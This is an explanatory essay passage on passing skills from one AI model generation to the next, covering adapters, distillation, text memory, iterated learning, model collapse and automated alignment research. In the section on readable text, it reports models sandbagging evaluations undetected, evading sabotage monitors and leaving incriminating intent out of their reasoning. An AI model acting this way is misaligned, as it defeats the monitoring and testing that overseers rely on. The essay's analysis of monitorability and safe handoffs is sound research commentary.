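An adapter with room for 35 million bits may hold a skill that needs fewer. A table of all the sums of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, but the method of addition can be written in a few lines. In Basareh and colleagues' experiments, facts that followed a pattern, such as B being A's sibling whenever A is B's, needed smaller models than random facts did. This saving disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so ordinary training may miss a shorter solution that the network could hold.

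Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, that adjust a version of Qwen2.5 with 7.6 billion weights. The model's score on school mathematics rose from 76% to 91%, though another table in the paper uses a baseline of 88.2% from other researchers, which would make the gain much smaller. Across six mathematics tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when training changed every weight.

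The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is too little to hold school mathematics. The model could already do most of it, and the numbers made it use that ability more effectively. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its earlier training. The numbers are also useless without the original weights and the fixed random tables through which they act. What a predecessor needs to send therefore depends on what its successor lacks.

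How a model learns a skill can also affect how much storage the skill takes up. Tan and colleagues trained adapters to add three-digit numbers, either by imitating written answers or by reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the adapters trained by imitation stored about three times as much information about the training examples. When the researchers planted random two-digit secrets in the answers, imitation stored 92% of the secrets' content. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never produced the secrets and so never earned a reward for them. Distillation on written answers is also imitation, so a successor trained this way may use capacity to store incidental details of its predecessor's outputs.

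### Applying the theorems to language models

Servedio's bound and the fact that different parities agree on half of all inputs are theorems. The proof that pseudorandom functions are hard to learn depends on cryptographic assumptions being true, and the method for extracting trees is guaranteed to work only if the network represents each step linearly. Language models seem to represent many concepts linearly, but nobody has shown that they do this for every step of a complicated skill. The storage figures are measurements, mostly from small models that memorized random data.

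Treating a language model's skill as one of the three functions is an analogy. It seems to fit the weighted judgement best, since 144 written criteria still missed part of what readers like in a story. However, that result doesn't show that the missing part is a sum of weak cues.

Pseudorandom functions are probably a poor model of ordinary skills. A language model learned its skills through gradient training, so gradient training on some data must be able to produce them. If no successor could learn a skill from examples, somebody most likely planted it on purpose, as with a response to a secret code.

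But a successor may learn much less from a predecessor's outputs than from the data the predecessor learned from. Suppose the predecessor read the ten secret positions in a document and learned to apply them. A successor trained only on its answers of "odd" and "even" would have to work out the positions from those answers, which gradient training does very badly. Adding the sentence that lists the positions to the successor's training data could solve the problem, provided somebody knew that the sentence mattered.

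## The trade-off between readable and high-fidelity transfer

Readable transfer uses a medium that people can inspect and understand, such as a handoff note. It usually passes on less than copying weights or training on a predecessor's outputs. Developers may therefore have to choose between knowing what a successor receives and giving it more of its predecessor's abilities. The table compares the routes and lists generated data and soft labels separately because people can read answers more easily than lists of probabilities.

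| Route | How much it carries | Can people inspect it? | Can developers leave out unwanted parts? | Does it work across architectures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | What the writer can state and fit in | Yes, though some words affect models in ways readers can't see | Yes, sentence by sentence | Yes, if the successor has the abilities the text assumes |
| Generated data | Skills and habits that the chosen inputs bring out | Each example, but not everything a model learns from the set | Partly, because filters catch only what they recognize | Yes |
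| Soft labels | More per example than answers alone | Easily for 15 film tags, hardly at all for a whole vocabulary | Partly, by dropping inputs or answers | Yes, if both models choose from the same answers |
| Internal states | What a model has worked out about one input | Only with interpretive tools | With difficulty | Unevenly, and usually with a converter for each pair of models |
| Weights | Everything in a full copy, less in an adapter | Only with interpretive tools | With difficulty, except by leaving out a whole adapter | Conversion has passed on little so far |

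File size is a poor measure of how much of a skill is transferred. In *SkillMem*, Zhu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) stored written skills for Qwen3-8B in several forms. A skill took up 173 bytes as text, 9.6 kilobytes as a small set of trained vectors, 13.0 megabytes as cached keys and values, and 30.7 megabytes as an adapter. The adapter was about 177,000 times the size of the text, but the researchers made it from that text, so it may have held no more of the skill.

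### A user's history as text or as weights

An assistant that remembers its users can keep their history as text or train it into an adapter. *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using long conversation records from eight users and 1,438 questions about them. Some versions of Qwen3.5-9B had the conversations, or notes on them, in the prompt. Others had an adapter for each user and answered without any notes.

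The best adapters came from on-policy distillation. The teacher was the original model with recent notes in its prompt, and the student had no notes. The researchers used the forward divergence, which also worked better for teaching facts in Tang and Yang's experiments.

| How the model stored the history | All questions | Basic facts | Facts the user never gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the prompt, up to the length limit | 51.3% | 50.5% | 69.3% |
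| Notes in the prompt | 51.9% | 50.2% | 70.5% |
| A few notes retrieved for each question | 47.8% | 33.8% | 89.1% |
| Adapter, ordinary fine-tuning | 36.9% | 9.0% | 88.8% |
| Adapter, distillation | 59.9% | 54.3% | 81.7% |
| Distilled adapter, answers checked against notes | 66.1% | 59.2% | 99.4% |

The distilled adapter did better overall than any version that used only text, but this doesn't show that weights are the better medium. The same model scored 64.0% with the benchmark's own correct notes in its prompt. The text versions seem to have lost much of their accuracy because the model took poor notes. The training method also mattered more than the medium, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same material gave the worst result in the table.

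The adapter's advantage over retrieval also lasted only about 20 sessions. When the researchers repeated the questions 80 sessions later, the adapter's accuracy had fallen from 59.9% to 32.4%, and retrieval's from 47.8% to 40.1%. A text store can also return its source word for word, which is difficult with weights, as *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) notes. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) accordingly presents adapters as a complement to text, not a replacement.

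In *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) updated an adapter while an agent was still working. Whenever the agent's history grew too long, the agent wrote questions and answers about it, trained the adapter on them and cleared the history. On one test of long chat histories, Qwen3-8B scored 41.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers when it used the adapter, 31.7 when it kept written summaries and 29.0 when it retrieved notes. On another test, Qwen3-4B did about equally well with the adapter (25.72) and with retrieval (25.66).

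Both studies compare text and weights as ways to store information, mostly facts that fit in a sentence. They provide little information about skills that nobody can put into words.

### Combining written and trained skills

Skills are a better test of whether weights carry something that text leaves out. *SkillSmith* (Dery, Tjandra and colleagues, 2026) used prefixes, which are short sets of keys and values that a model treats as if they came from text it had already read. Training sets these keys and values directly, so they need not correspond to any text. *SkillSmith* trained a version of Gemma 3 to produce a prefix for a new task from the prefixes for two related tasks, along with written descriptions and a few examples.

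They then compared versions that received different inputs, counting a win whenever one version predicted a task's correct answers better than another. The results were Elo ratings, as in chess:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

The version with no inputs was rated 1209, the version with only the trained prefixes 1455, the version with only text 1622, and the version with both 1714. By this formula, the version with both should beat the text-only version on about 63% of tasks, and the text-only version should beat the prefix-only version on about 72%.

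So the text contributed more than the prefixes, but the prefixes added something that this text lacked. That information may not have been tacit, because the text included only 4 to 16 examples of each related task, while the prefixes had been trained on larger sets. A longer text might have supplied the same information. An ordinary prompt containing examples of the new task was also highly competitive with the generated prefix until the researchers fine-tuned the prefix on that task.

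### The case for text that people can read

Text is easier to correct than weights. If a user moves house, an editor can replace the old address in the notes. When Fang and colleagues retrained adapters on earlier answers to prevent forgetting, the adapters did worse on facts that had changed, because they relearned outdated values from those answers.

Missing information is also easier to spot in a text than in an adapter. If a search of the notes finds no salary, that suggests the user never gave one. The researchers could not search the adapters this way, and the adapters sometimes produced made-up but specific salaries and body weights, which varied when the researchers asked again later.

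The strongest reason to prefer text may be that it leaves out much that nobody chose to pass on. The number lists in the owl experiment, for example, affected only models that trained on them. Developers can also end a note's influence by removing it from the prompt, unless they have trained the successor on it.

### What readable transfer leaves behind

Selection also discards competence, such as the part of readers' taste in stories that written criteria missed, and it can discard good dispositions for the same reason. Fang and colleagues included training questions about things the users had never mentioned, with refusals as the correct answers. When they left these questions out, accuracy on such cases fell from 88% to 1%, although the original model, with notes in its prompt, had handled about 70% of them correctly. The researchers knew which disposition they had removed, but developers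 who select what to pass on could remove another without knowing it was there.

Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer whatever performs best. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, a team of agents took 33.7 seconds when the agents exchanged text and 8.2 seconds when they exchanged internal states. Adding a written skill to the faster team raised its time to 13.0 seconds, while adding it as trained vectors instead left the time at about 8.0 seconds.

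Storing knowledge in weights isn't always more economical, though. Fang and colleagues estimate that writing a user's history into an adapter breaks even after about 600 questions compared with rereading the full history each time. Compared with retrieving a few notes, it takes on the order of 100,000 questions to break even, and this estimate doesn't count the distillation itself.

### Whether text is still readable

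People can understand every word of a text and still misjudge its effect on a model, as with the word "lack" in prompts for Gemma.

Written reasoning raises the same problem on a larger scale. It is often the fullest account a model gives of its work, and developers use it both to train successors and to check them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes it as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour, in this case by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only what a model does.

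By September 2026, at least one leading model had become harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* reports that Astra was harder to monitor at most output lengths. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and considers it better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

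*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, though it still finds the reasoning legible and informative. In one incident report, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

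Training that penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning may make that reasoning harder to monitor, since the model could learn to leave out a bad intention instead of giving it up. OpenAI disclosed that it accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear harm to monitorability but expects that enough of this pressure would cause some. Monitoring may also become harder because models need to write less. OpenAI says Astra can now do many more tasks without written reasoning.

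These changes affect some handoffs more than others. A successor can learn a sound method from written reasoning even if the predecessor didn't follow it. But if the predecessor solves a problem without writing down the steps, the successor can't learn the method from the text. And if the predecessor took a forbidden shortcut and left it out of its written reasoning, developers have less reason to exclude that record from the successor's training data.

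Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish several measurements, including a score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow a model's reasoning. A high score would not show that the reasoning is true. They also recommend rewording the reasoning and checking whether the model's performance drops, which would suggest that the exact words carried information that readers can't see. Developers could test a handoff note the same way by giving one copy of the successor the original and another a paraphrase. They would first have to check that the paraphrase keeps the meaning.

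### Auditing, practice and keeping the predecessor

Developers can combine methods by training a successor on its predecessor's outputs and then auditing the result. This allows them to pass on skills that nobody can describe, but the audit requires a large set of tests, which may still miss a trait that nobody thought to look for.

In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of this drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

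An audit works better when there is something to check the answers against. In the last row of the memory table, the system compared each of the adapter's answers with the written notes, kept 38% of the answers, and had the original model answer the other questions from the notes. This raised overall accuracy by 6.2 points, although accuracy on questions about conflicting memories fell from 76.0% to 66.1%. A measure of the model's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance, so the system could not limit its checks to answers the model seemed unsure of. Developers would have no written notes to check a tacit skill against.

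Another strategy is to pass on text and let the successor relearn the skill by practice. Developers can read everything the predecessor passes on, and practice may leave more of its incidental habits behind, as reinforcement learning did with the secrets that Tan and colleagues planted. But practice takes computing time and requires tasks whose results developers can score. The successor may also learn a different method from its predecessor's, and practice doesn't train it to recover a disposition that doesn't affect its score.

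Ren and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for this strategy. They used reinforcement learning to train agents both to do their tasks and to write better memories. On long chat histories, agents that kept written summaries improved by 3.3 points, and those that updated an adapter improved by 4.9. Practice helped the agents that relied on text but did not close the gap with those that used adapters. The experiment involved no successor, so it can't show how much of a predecessor's skill would be recovered through practice.

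Developers can also keep the predecessor running as a reference. They could then give it a case that no stored example covers and compare its answer with the successor's. This requires hardware and upkeep, and works only for cases that somebody thinks to raise. If the successor needs the predecessor's answer every time, the developers haven't really replaced the old model.

Fang and colleagues give a small example of how a fixed reference helps. When each newly trained student became the teacher for the next session, errors accumulated and accuracy collapsed late in the series. Using the original model as the teacher throughout raised accuracy by about 14 points. However, that teacher also had up-to-date notes, which a retired predecessor would not have unless somebody supplied them.

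### When better methods improve both

The trade-off may hardly exist for a fact or a short rule, such as the ten positions in a sparse parity. A long-lived fact about a user may also be safer in a searchable note than in an adapter that loses it.

Sometimes a readable step improves training. Ren and colleagues tried three kinds of training material for their adapters in Qwen3-4B. On long chat histories, the model scored 10.4 after training on the raw history, 35.4 after training on free summaries, and 41.2 after training on questions and answers. People can also inspect the questions and answers and remove mistakes before training.

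Zhu and colleagues also started from readable text, training their vectors to reproduce a written skill's effect on the model's predictions. Vectors made directly from successful and failed attempts, without a written skill or training, gave much less reliable results. Developers who keep the written skill can edit it and train new vectors, but they would have to test the vectors separately because nothing guarantees that the vectors do only what the text describes.

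It is unclear whether the trade-off will shrink as models improve. In Fang and colleagues' tests, the distilled adapter's lead over notes in the prompt fell from 9.4 points with a 4-billion-weight model to 1.2 points with a 27-billion-weight one. Zhu and colleagues' vectors helped a 4-billion-weight model most and did not consistently help a 14-billion-weight one. On long chat histories, however, the lead of Ren and colleagues' adapter over the best text method grew from 4.8 points with a 4-billion-weight model to 10.2 points with an 8-billion-weight one. All these models are small by the standards of 2026.

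The trade-off is hardest to avoid when a skill cannot be described briefly and developers want the successor to match its predecessor closely. For example, a newspaper might want a new model to choose stories exactly as the old one did. If the new model followed written criteria, editors could see and debate the standards, but some of the choices would probably change. Training it on the old model's choices could preserve more of them, but could also preserve preferences that the editors would have rejected if they had known about them.

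## Repeated handoffs over many generations

A loss too small to notice in one upgrade can add up over many. If each generation of models keeps 90% of an unstated skill and nothing restores the rest, about 43% (0.9^8) is left after eight handoffs. To have 90% left after eight, each handoff would have to preserve about 98.7%.

Real chains need not follow this curve, because a successor also learns from sources other than its predecessor. Suppose each generation relearns a fifth of whatever is missing, through practice or from the data its ancestors trained on. With *s* for the share of the skill that a generation has,

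next s = 0.9 s + 0.2 × (1 − 0.9 s)

The share then levels off at about 71% instead of falling towards zero. The long-run share depends as much on the rate of recovery as on the rate of loss. A model can relearn how to repair spreadsheets because failed repairs show up in the results. A habit such as asking before deleting files gets no such feedback unless some test or user penalizes its absence.

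### When each learner sees only the last one's output

The extreme case is a chain in which nobody has any other source. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up. Each learner sees some data from the learner before it, adopts a rule that might explain the data, and uses that rule to produce data for the next. Every learner begins with the same prior, which is the probability it gives each rule before seeing any data, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

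P(rule | data) = P(data | rule) × P(rule) / P(data)

It then picks a rule at random with these updated probabilities.

Their example has two rules for when to say the word "gavagai". Suppose the rules agree about half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and learners start out giving rule A a probability of 60%. Each learner sees one object and hears whether the previous speaker says the word. The formulas then give these chances that a learner adopts rule A:

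| Handoffs | First speaker used rule A | First speaker used rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 56% |
| 8 | 60% | 60% |

After eight handoffs, the first speaker's rule makes no visible difference, and the chance that a learner adopts rule A is 60%, the same as the learners' prior. The first speaker's influence fades because the prior affects every handoff, while the first speaker directly affects only one. Larger samples would slow the drift, but it would still end at 60%. The chain preserves the original rule only if the two rules never agree and speakers never make mistakes.

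Learners that always choose the most probable rule exaggerate their prior instead of reproducing it. With the same numbers, the chain ends up using rule A about 95% of the time, and would do so for any prior between 50% and 95%. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as choosing the most probable rule. A slight leaning shared by successive models could therefore become nearly universal.

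The prior here includes everything that makes one rule easier to learn than another, such as the learner's other data and its memory limits. In a language model, that would include its architecture and the text it was trained on before it saw anything from its predecessor. The predecessor's most distinctive habits are then the most likely to be lost. If most of that text shows people pressing ahead with a task, each successor has to learn the habit of stopping to ask after already learning to expect the opposite.

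*Iterated Learning* (Kalish, 2007) reports an experiment in which people learned a mathematical relationship from earlier participants, and the chains drifted towards the learners' biases as predicted. But the theorem assumes that all learners have the same prior, that each has one teacher, and that the languages have no connection with the structure of the world they describe. When researchers dropped the last assumption, chains settled on languages that reflected both the structure of the world and the learners' expectations. Learning from several teachers also weakens the link between the prior and the outcome. Successive language models differ in their training, and most are still trained on a great deal of text that no predecessor produced, so the theorem describes a pressure on them but does not determine the outcome.

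### Human chains that improved

Chains can also gain knowledge. *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game, then wrote a message for the next player. Their pay depended partly on how well that player did.

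The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and the number rose by about 1.5 with each generation. Later players also needed fewer key presses per level. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person in a separate group who played alone with unlimited lives, and used about as many lives. In Liu's relay games, a chain of AI agents learned less than one agent did alone.

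The two experiments used different games, so the comparison is loose, but the way people wrote their messages may explain part of the difference. The text box already contained the message they had inherited, which they could edit, extend or delete. About 80% of the edits were additions, and the median message grew from two sentences to six. Players who did badly changed less of the text than players who did well, so they often left good advice in place, and some chains recovered at once. In some cases, one player finished a whole game, the next failed its first level, and the third finished the game.

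Every player could also learn from playing the game, which could expose a false claim in the message. The theorem leaves out this kind of recovery. The messages seem to have passed on rules better than dexterity, though. In some games, results varied widely from one player to the next. Tessler and colleagues attribute this to differences in the players' existing skill, especially in games that require fast keyboard control.

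### Models trained on model output

Language models can deteriorate badly when each is trained on text generated by the one before, a problem researchers call model collapse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new version on text from the previous version. Given a prompt about medieval architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

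Rare behaviours disappear first. If a model shows a behaviour in one of every 1,000 outputs, and its successor trains on a random sample of 1,000 outputs, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that the sample contains no example of it. Later generations then have nothing to copy. Much of a model's most valuable judgement may concern cases this rare.

When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random tenth of the original text into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in the same year why keeping old data helps. In a simple statistical model, they compared a chain that replaces its data at every generation with one that adds each generation's output to everything before it. The error that comes from learning on limited data grows as follows after *n* generations, as a multiple of the first generation's:

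data replaced: n

data accumulated: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After eight generations, the predicted error is 8 times the first generation's if new data replaces the old, and 1.53 times if the data accumulates. With accumulation, it never exceeds 1.65 times, however long the chain runs. Experiments with small language models also showed deterioration when the data were replaced and none when they accumulated.

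This is reassuring about general language ability, which models learn from the original text, but less so about a skill that a predecessor developed later, through reinforcement learning or months of correction by its developers. The original text may contain no examples of that skill, so developers would have to archive the later training material too.

### AI systems that build their successors

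Some safety researchers propose that AI systems eventually take over the work of building and aligning the next generation, which they call "passing the buck". People might still approve each step, but their approval would have little effect on safety. The case for doing this depends on two conditions:

- The AI agents are more capable than the people they replace in every respect that matters for the task (the capability condition).
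- They are about as safe as they appear to be in tests, and will stay at least as safe as the people they replace until the task is done (the trust condition).

Developers could test the first by removing a year of safety research from an agent's training data and asking it to make the same discoveries. The second is harder to test because the agents must not be hiding bad intentions, and the tests must resemble the real work, which could amount to years of human effort.

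Supporters answer the last difficulty by induction. If the first agents keep themselves and their successors safe as well as people would, and each generation can do the same for the next, no generation has to manage more than a small change. They compare this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a gentle push. They also require that the agents not all go wrong in the same way, because identical copies might all accept the same bad argument.

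Drift between generations is corrected only if somebody notices it. Suppose the first model is good at sensing when evidence is too thin but can't explain how it does this. Its successor passes every written test but is slightly more credulous. That successor then judges the next model by its own standard, so the standard has shifted along with the behavior it is meant to correct. Preserving the skill over many generations therefore takes more than a good handoff. Each generation has to recognize a quality it can't describe, in a model that may think differently.

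*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, describes a more ambitious hope, that AI systems good enough at the start would make each generation better aligned and wiser than the last. It calls this state a "Basin of Good Deference". The first systems would not have to be perfect, and people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation was good enough to make them. Redwood tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% if the starting point is good and the systems have a little time to spare, but says nobody knows how easy the basin is to reach, or whether it exists.

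A small difference in how much each generation improves can determine whether judgement grows or declines. If a handoff preserves 95% of some kind of judgement and each generation then improves it by 8%, the combined factor is 1.026, and judgement grows by about 23% over eight generations. If each generation improves it by only 4%, the factor is 0.988, and judgement declines by about 9%. A developer would have to tell these cases apart early, without an agreed score for judgement. Redwood Research recognizes that people can't effectively check an AI system's work on improving its successors, and that the systems themselves may not know how much effort this work needs.

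### Safety research without clear criteria

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that even honest, well-meaning systems could mislead their developers about the next generation. It considers a chain in which each agent helps people estimate the probability that its successor is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the successor, which then helps to assess the one after it.

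Much of this work consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people judge in systematically flawed ways. One is deciding what an honesty test implies about how a model would behave in situations too dangerous to try. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. If ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million when their errors are independent, but it could be 20% when all ten depend on one doubtful assumption.

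People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers miss. Agents with the same weights and training data are also likely to repeat one another's errors. In physics, later experiments usually expose a mistake, but here the first clear sign of one might be the behaviour of a dangerous model already in use.

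This is a problem of tacit knowledge as well as safety. Researchers who are good at weighing evidence can't fully state how they do it, so they can't write a complete rubric for an agent. They could train the agent on their verdicts, but it might only learn to predict those verdicts, like the human simulator in the vault example.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers some replies in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, in which experiments or proofs can settle disputes, and people have a good record of evaluating such work. Developers could automate this part first, then use it to study how models generalize, detect scheming and build better tools for checking the remaining, more philosophical work. They can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of research, for instance by measuring how reliably an agent's judgement carries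 over from questions they can check to harder ones. People can keep reviewing the work while agents do most of it, and step in when they find a problem.

These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that apparently clear-cut tasks contain judgement calls, such as which kinds of misbehaviour to look for, so an experiment can be sound and still miss what matters. Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance would enable untrained people to evaluate new research in string theory. But his emphasis on process seems right for knowledge that nobody can write down. People often trust an expert's unstated judgement because of the expert's record, and developers can build such a record for an agent if they have enough cases with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking these cases from research finished after the agent's training data ends, and from tasks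 that specialists can judge easily but other people can't.

### Archives, retired models and a fixed baseline

Iterated learning drifts when each generation learns only from the previous one's output, and an archive of raw records removes that condition. But the archive preserves only what somebody recorded, and a very large one will need summaries. Bowkis and colleagues propose replacing a large body of research with a few new studies, scored by how well another agent can use them to predict the conclusions of the originals. Developers who do this should still keep the originals.

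Storing retired models preserves much more. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and record any preferences it has about future models. The interviews protect skills less well than the weights do, because models describe their own general habits poorly.

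Stored weights can pass on an old model's tacit knowledge only if someone runs the model. Anthropic did not promise to keep every model available to users, explaining that the cost of doing so rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Running old models for occasional tests would cost far less than serving them continuously.

The most useful of those tests may be to compare each generation with the first as well as with its predecessor. Suppose developers keep 100 difficult cases, and each new model answers two of them differently from the model before it. Each upgrade would look minor, but after ten upgrades as many as 20 answers could differ from the first model's. Developers should also keep the original graders, because if they replace the graders with every generation, the grading standards can drift along with the models.

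A changed answer may be an improvement, so the aim can't be to keep the number of changed answers at zero. People would have to read the changed answers and decide which changes they want. The first model will also become less useful as a baseline as its successors take on work it couldn't do. Developers could add a later model as a second baseline, preferably before they need it, while people who worked with that model can still say which of its habits they relied on.
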